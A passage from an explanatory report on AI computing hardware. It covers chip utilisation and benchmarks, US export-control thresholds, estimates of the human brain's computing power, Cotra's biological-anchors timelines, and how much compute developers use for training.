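Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a similar language model, and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time the chips spend exchanging data. Each pass also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which limits a system to about 200 passes per second and makes the first rows of the table far too optimistic. These corrections lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

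Epoch AI then applied the model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Together, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Output falls by a factor of 40 even though the chips' peak rate is the same in both cases.

### Communication between chips

A model with a trillion weights does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across several. The chips must then exchange results many times for every batch. An H100 can exchange 3,350 gigabytes per second with its own memory, but only 900 with the other chips in its server and typically about 50 with other servers.

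Adding chips shortens the arithmetic but does not shorten the communication in proportion. Suppose a training step takes 0.95 seconds of arithmetic and 0.05 seconds of communication. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 0.095 seconds. If the communication still takes 0.05 seconds, the whole step takes 0.145 seconds, and the system is only 6.9 times as fast. With that communication time, no number of chips could make it more than 20 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes.

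Good engineering can keep the loss small up to thousands of chips. MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the round's DeepSeek-V3 test, 256 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips took 16.12 minutes and 1,024 took 4.14, so four times as many chips were 3.9 times as fast. Google reports 96% efficiency for its TPUs up to 4,096 chips.

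The losses grow in larger systems. Increasing the number of GB300s from 8,192 to 10,240 cut the time from 1.53 to 1.38 minutes, so 25% more chips added only 11% to the speed. In Google's cloud, 256 GB300s took 31.96 minutes. The 10,240-chip system had 40 times as many chips and was 23 times as fast, which is 58% of the speedup perfect scaling would give, though a different company ran it. Communication is only part of the cause, because larger systems also usually process more text between weight updates and may then need more text in total to reach the same quality. Extra chips helped much less in another test, in which a model learned by attempting coding tasks.

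### Model FLOP utilisation

For a whole training run, developers combine these losses in one number, model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP the model needs per token) / (number of chips × peak rate of one chip)

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights.

Google reported an MFU of 46% for PaLM in 2022. In 2024 Meta reported 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the total batch size the same, so each chip in the larger run did less arithmetic between exchanges of data. MFU fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on much longer texts.

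Chips also lose time during steps with low arithmetic intensity and while waiting for another group of chips to finish its part of the model. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. MFU doesn't count this repeated arithmetic, even though it keeps the chips busy.

Hardware failures cause a further loss that steady-state MFU does not include. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, although the system spent more than 90% of that time training. With an MFU of 41% and exactly 90% of the time spent training, the average rate would be 37% of peak.

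MFU also depends on which peak rate goes into the formula. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, and the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. Its chips therefore averaged

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

DeepSeek used H800s, which have the same arithmetic rates as H100s. Its arithmetic rate works out to 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak but only 17% of their 8-bit peak. Because DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic in 8 bits, 17% is the fairer measure of how much of the hardware's potential it used, though 35% is easier to compare with Meta's 16-bit figures.

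### The Inference Performance Index

Running a trained model is called inference. Agents now account for much of it, working through long tasks and adding to the text the model must hold in memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, published by Epoch AI on 9 November, Li (2026) proposed an index for comparing chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A chip's score depends on its arithmetic rate, the size and bandwidth of its memory, the speed of its links to other chips, and whether it can calculate with fewer bits. The unit is one GB300, so the world's capacity is

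inference capacity = sum over chip models of (number of chips × score relative to a GB300)

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 equals about 25 H100s on this index, although its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times that of an H100. A GB300 equals eight H200s, so an H200 equals about three H100s, even though those two chips have the same peak rate.

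The size of the memory explains much of this. At Kimi K2.6's rate of about 35 kilobytes per token, 262,000 tokens need a cache of 9.2 gigabytes. The model's weights need 500 gigabytes, and whatever memory remains can hold caches:

| System | Total memory | Left for caches | Conversations per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 1.9 |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 8.5 |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 GB | 20,200 GB | 31 |

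By this simple count, a GB300 is worth 16 H100s, before counting any difference in speed. The ratio depends heavily on the model's size. With 250 gigabytes of weights, the H100 server would have 390 gigabytes left instead of 140, and the ratio would fall to about six.

The index is calculated from specifications, so it leaves out how well software uses each chip. When Epoch AI tested it with the newer model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. This shortfall would not affect comparisons if it were the same for every chip, but it may differ for older or less common chips because of their software.

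On 18 November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while its peak 8-bit rate grew 2.6-fold. The range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not the choice of workload, which probably matters more.

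Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including Blackwell Ultra, had 73% of the inference capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak arithmetic. Per unit of peak arithmetic, Blackwell chips had 2.7 times the inference capacity of the other chips. This was partly a one-time gain from a change of generation. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the total inference capacity of those sold a year earlier. The stock grew faster than that, so its growth should slow.

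In May, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing only 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and text length. It based this on growth of 3.4-fold a year in total arithmetic capacity and 4.1-fold in total memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is uncertain because Epoch AI has to estimate how Nvidia's sales divided between the H100 and the H200, which has 43% more bandwidth. The May estimate and the November index also cover different periods, and the index's workload gives more weight to large memories.

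### Measured benchmarks

Some measured results disagree with the index. It rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at about 1.9 times a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same Blackwell Ultra silicon. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists results from MLPerf Inference, the consortium's benchmark for running models. Divided by the number of chips, they show almost no gain from the larger group:

| Model | GB300s in 72-chip racks | B300s in groups of 8 | Ratio |
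|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8,661 tokens/s per chip | 8,791 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 14,530 | 13,937 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 271 | 246 | 1.10 |

These tests use much shorter texts than the index does, and Nvidia lists no limit on how long users wait. Under those conditions, a group of eight has enough memory for large batches. The index may be accurate for long agent sessions even though the larger rack helps little in these tests.

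MLCommons published the first results of a newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, on 23 November 2026. It reports how a system performs with different numbers of users instead of giving one score. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per request, and the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, total output fell to 804 tokens per second, but each request received 161 and the corresponding wait fell to 0.2 seconds. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within set time limits.

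InferenceX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, runs every night on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis argues that a fixed result quickly goes out of date because software improvements can arrive days apart. MLPerf's latest training round supports this, as software alone made Nvidia's existing chips 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* also criticises other benchmarks because companies often submit software tuned for the test, though SemiAnalysis has an interest in the comparison because it publishes a competing benchmark. Another weakness of MLPerf is that companies choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that AMD had no result to compare with Nvidia's largest system.

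In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a coding workload to InferenceX with conversations of up to a million tokens, in which the cache already holds more than 95% of the input. A similar benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, counts how many coding agents a system can serve within set limits on speed and waiting time. NVIDIA reports that GB300s served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. A GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200, so this is roughly 40 times as many per chip, compared with 8 times on Epoch AI's index. NVIDIA's figure is a maximum from one model and one set of limits, so it is a poor guide to the average gain.

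Equipment around the chips can matter as much as the chips. WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on recorded coding sessions for eight hours. The server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens when it kept old caches in shared flash storage instead of recalculating them. Both companies have a commercial interest in this result, but it is plausible for long sessions because 60% of the prefill work without the extra storage was repetition.

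### What US export controls measure

The US government has to decide which chips are too powerful to sell to China without a licence, and its main measure is a peak rate. Total processing performance (TPP) is the dense peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. For the H100 it is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

with 8-bit numbers and almost the same with 16-bit numbers.

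The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 if their links to other chips could also carry 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later the government dropped the link-speed condition. It kept the 4,800 threshold and added two lower ones for dense chips: a TPP of at least 2,400 with a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

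Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below these limits. It can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. The 2023 rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4.0 terabytes per second, 19% more than the H100.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 / H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |
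| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| Attainable rate for one user, 8-bit weights (trillion per second) | 6.7 | 8.0 | 1.19 |
| Users needed to reach peak | 295 | 37 | 0.13 |

An H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H100 for training but slightly faster at generating text for a few users at once. Beyond about 44 users, the H100 is faster because its rate exceeds the H20's peak.

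In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but that summer it said it would grant licences. In January 2026 it added a memory bandwidth limit to its published policy for reviewing licences. Officials would consider applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, while its B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8.

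### When peak operations are the right measure

Epoch AI calls operations per second "the single most useful metric" for AI chips because their basic purpose is to perform operations. It also calls its totals an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper.

The argument for using peak operations is strongest for training. Large training runs process enough tokens at once to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, and the reported MFUs of 38% to 46% vary much less than the output of chips running a model. Peak operations are also a reasonable guide to prefill, and to growth over many years if designers keep arithmetic and memory roughly in balance. They are a poor guide to how many agents the world's chips can serve, or to the value of a chip like the H20 to a company that mainly runs models.

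Peak rates have recently understated progress, but they may overstate it for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin, 3.3 times the GB300's 15. But on Epoch AI's index, the gain for agentic inference is only about 2.2 times, and ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Rubin was at most twice as fast per chip in the training tests.

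## Comparing hardware with the human brain

Forecasters became interested in the world's computing capacity partly because of an argument that human-level AI will arrive at about the time affordable computers match the estimated number of operations per second the human brain performs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits this approach to Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Dividing the world's computing capacity by the brain's estimated rate gives the number of minds that existing hardware could run, if somebody had the software.

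### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

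10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^8 MIPS for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. In the mid-1980s Moravec used the number of neurons instead of volume and got 10^7 MIPS. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^6 MIPS.

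Moravec also checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching that speed would have taken about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share, and one-third or one-three-hundredth would have been just as hard to refute.

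### Counting synapses

A second method counts the signals between neurons. Carlsmith (2020) used it in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

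This range assumes that learning doesn't push the total above it and that other processes, such as slower chemical signals, add little. It also assumes that simple models of a neuron are good enough. One much more detailed model would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith compared the range with estimates based on artificial neural networks. One image-recognition network needs 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumed that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs to this calculation "very made-up".

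The main estimates, each in its own unit, are:

| Method | Estimate for the brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina calculation, scaled by volume | 10^8 MIPS |
| Synapses and firing rates | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Image-recognition networks, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Energy limit for ordinary computing on the brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
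| Signals crossing synapses | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. Calling an amount of computing power enough is a weaker claim than calling it equivalent to the brain, because a more efficient design might do the same tasks with less.

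### Traversed edges

The last row of the table comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), which measures communication instead of arithmetic. The traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark measures how fast a supercomputer follows links while searching a large random network. AI Impacts treated each synapse as a link and each signal as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second through each, the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2014, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

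AI Impacts chose this measure because moving data often limits the performance of large computers, and because the brain seems to use at least a tenth of its energy for communication. It also considered signals between neurons easier to count than the brain's "operations".

Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every traversed edge per second (TEPS). At that ratio, the brain's TEPS correspond to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which overlaps the top of Carlsmith's range. But the overlap only weakly confirms the estimates, because both methods multiply synapses by firing rates. They differ mainly in how many FLOP they count per signal, with 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's method and 500 to 600 in the TEPS conversion.

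### How many minds the world's hardware could run

For its 2015 estimate of the world's computing capacity, AI Impacts collected estimates of the brain's computing power that ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. The lowest matches Grace's conversion of Moravec's 10^8 MIPS to FLOP/s. Dividing the world's capacity by the median gave the equivalent of 200 to 1,500 human minds, while dividing the highest capacity estimate by the lowest brain estimate gave 50 million.

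The table repeats the calculation for AI chips. Epoch AI's sales data imply about 42 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026, with a combined peak of 8.3 × 10^22 dense 8-bit operations per second.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Minds on all hardware, end of 2015 | Minds on AI chips, September 2026 (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 7 to 50 million | 2.8 billion |
| 10^15 | 200,000 to 1.5 million | 83 million |
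| 10^18 | 200 to 1,500 | 83,000 |
| 10^25 | 0.00002 to 0.00015 | 0.008 |

The comparison depends far more on the brain estimate than on the hardware estimate. Using 16-bit rates would halve the last column, and using the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate would divide it by about 30, but the choice of brain estimate changes it by a factor of more than 300 billion. The difference between the two columns does not measure growth, because the first covers all kinds of hardware and the second only AI chips.

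AI chips match far fewer brains in memory than in arithmetic speed. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 10^14 bytes for the brain. An H100's 8-bit peak would cover two brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but its 80 gigabytes of memory would hold only 1/1,250 of one. If every H100-equivalent came with 80 gigabytes, the chips of September 2026 could hold about 34,000 different minds, compared with the 83 million their arithmetic speed would cover.

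### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1974 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years. By 1998 he had raised his estimate to 10^14 and expected home computers to reach it before 2030.

Moravec gave separate dates for hardware and for intelligence, which later writers have sometimes merged. AI Futures Project reports that in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010. Moravec says that in his book of that year, *Mind Children*, he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. The book's 2010 date was for a $10 million supercomputer. In his article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

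Moravec's hardware forecast of 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 is coming true only if one counts graphics chips and short number formats. An H100 at $25,000 provides that rate for about $1,260 in 8-bit arithmetic, but for about $37,000 in 32-bit. The cheapest consumer GPUs of 2017 provided it in 32-bit for about $3,000. On ordinary processors, the closest match to Moravec's MIPS, it cost about $1.1 million in 2015. Even if that price has fallen by 14% a year since, it is still about $200,000.

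Moravec's forecast left room for growth in computing power to slow. AI researchers in 1998 typically used machines that ran at 500 MIPS, and reaching 10^8 MIPS from there takes about 17.6 doublings. At the yearly doubling he observed in the late 1990s, machines would have reached that level in about 2016. Reaching it by 2030 required a doubling only every 22 months.

Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure much earlier. Roadrunner ran at 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, ten times the rate he thought necessary, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had expected such a delay, arguing in 1998 that nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person, so AI would not arrive until hardware was cheap.

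According to AI Futures Project, Kurzweil and Legg predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. It is too early to judge that prediction, but AI has come much closer to human level than most researchers expected. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many of them thought it more believable that human-level AI would take a few centuries. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours.

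### From running a brain to training one

Hardware that can run a mind may still be far too slow to train one, because training means running a model over and over. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, therefore replaced the brain's rate, in FLOP/s, with a total amount of computation, in FLOP. The report was about "transformative" AI, defined in AXRP's 2021 interview with Cotra, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

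For a model about as large as the brain, the calculation is

training compute = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples.

Suppose a model runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If the model has to work for an hour before it learns whether it did well, training takes 3.6 × 10^31 FLOP. Cotra called the time before this feedback the effective horizon and considered values from seconds to years.

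Other anchors did not use this formula. The largest, about 10^41 FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors, then projected when a developer could afford that much computation for training, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

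Two years later Cotra had moved the median to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives several reasons. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up everything else. That would take a smaller model and shorter training examples than automating all of science. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. At her assumed doubling time of two and a half years, that error equaled about eight years of progress in hardware prices.

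The largest error was probably in the forecast for algorithms, the part that Cotra had studied least. Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra had expected effective compute, which combines physical computing with better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times. Growing by a factor of 10^12 takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate.

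### The weakest step

The faster computing grows, the less uncertainty about the brain affects the estimated date when hardware matches it. Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000. Growth by that factor takes 33 years if only FLOP/s per dollar improves, at 32% a year, but less than four years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

The inference from equal computing to equal ability is weaker, because faster growth in computing does not fix it. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use both energy and operations differently from brains. Without knowing which algorithm will work, one cannot tell how much computing it will need. Cotra's switch to training compute partly addresses this problem, because developers now produce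 the software by training it, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that a model needs about as much computing as a brain.

In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended hardware forecasts on historical grounds. He argued that computing was the input to AI that had changed most, since it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. Moravec had made a similar case from the field's early history. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS and made little progress. Then the available power began to double every year, and programs became able to recognise speech and read text. This is good evidence that AI needs fast hardware, but it does not show that the brain's computing rate is the right threshold.

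Alexander and his critics disagree about what Cotra's error means. Alexander thinks the method was largely sound, because correcting the growth rates in a later version of the model moves its forecast to 2030. He also says the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging estimates from an unsound method does not make them reliable. It gives the example of the evolution anchor, where over 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms, whose brains have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved. It also argues that letting models reason for longer before they answer sped up progress in a way that Cotra's model did not include. Alexander considers that change too small to explain the error. The corrected date of 2030 is weak evidence for either side because it matches current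 forecasts rather than an event that has happened.

Cotra now bases her forecasts on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which requires no estimate of the brain's computing power. In January 2026 she expected AI to manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year, and by March she had raised that to more than 100 hours. She put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

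## From installed chips to the compute used in training

Cotra's biological anchors report forecasts how much computation a future model would need. The amount an existing model used can be calculated from the inputs with simple arithmetic, but the largest developers now rarely publish those inputs.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

An outsider who knows something about the hardware can multiply

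training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

For 100,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, this gives

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so assuming 8-bit arithmetic and changing nothing else doubles the estimate. That is probably too high, because utilisation tends to fall when the peak rises. NVIDIA's *FP8 Training in NeMo AutoModel* reports that 8-bit arithmetic made training only a little over 1.2 times as fast on eight H100s. DeepSeek's V3 training run reached only 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak.

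| Assumption for 100,000 H100s over 90 days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, 30% utilisation | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit peak, 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit peak, 40% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 1.2 times as fast as the 16-bit run at 40% | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit peak, 17% utilisation, as for DeepSeek V3 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

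The other method needs no hardware details. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters is another word for weights. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On 16,384 H100s at 41% utilisation, it would take about 66 days without interruptions.

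For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula uses the number of active parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so counting all of them would make the estimate 18 times too high. If developers train a model on the same text more than once, the token count includes every pass.

In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI disclosed only that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It does not adjust its totals for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

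When developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much a model with a given score probably used. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. These estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects test scores, because they are calculated from an assumed relationship between the two.

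Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they could be. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Epoch classes its GPT-4 estimate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative because the details of the hardware came from second-hand reports. If the factor of 31 is applied literally, the interval for GPT-4 runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

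### Who uses the world's AI chips

If all 42 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of September 2026 were used to train a single model for 90 days, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 420 times as much as the run of 100,000 H100s. No developer controls more than a fraction of these chips, and each divides its share among many jobs.

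Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, and about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and answering users in December 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then operating.

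| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's operating chips. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably used less than half. The lower estimate assumes slower installation and puts the world total at 12 million operating H100-equivalents, which raises the five's share to 51% and OpenAI's to about 15%.

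OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones, because the estimates from its disclosed power capacity and its cloud spending nearly agree, at 1.74 and 1.64 million. The same two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The main difficulty with Google DeepMind and Meta is estimating how much of the parent company's hardware goes to advertising and other businesses.

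These shares can change quickly. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal moved about 2% of the world's operating capacity from one developer to another. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the annual growth in compute spending at 4-fold for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold. Since a dollar also buys more computing each year, both companies have probably increased their shares since 2025.

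### How much goes to final runs

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between building models and answering users in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training. Most of the research budget goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. This work includes testing ideas at small scale, generating data and training models that are never released.

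Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share for three companies:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from their FLOP:

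cost = FLOP / (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% of the 16-bit peak takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.5 million at $2.25 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to range from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million, so the shares are rough. MiniMax's share also depends on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the research total still includes the work on them.

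These are shares of spending, and final training runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Experiments waste more chip time because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers decide what to try next.

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to establish whether it holds generally.

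If OpenAI had 11% of the world's operating chips, used half of them for research and devoted 9.6% of that computing power to the final training runs for released models, those runs used only about 0.5% of world capacity. The 9.6% figure is from 2024 and may have changed.

A developer can also choose between one large run and many small ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size each month. The same capacity could instead go to one run 20 times as large.

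### Why training runs have outgrown the stock of chips

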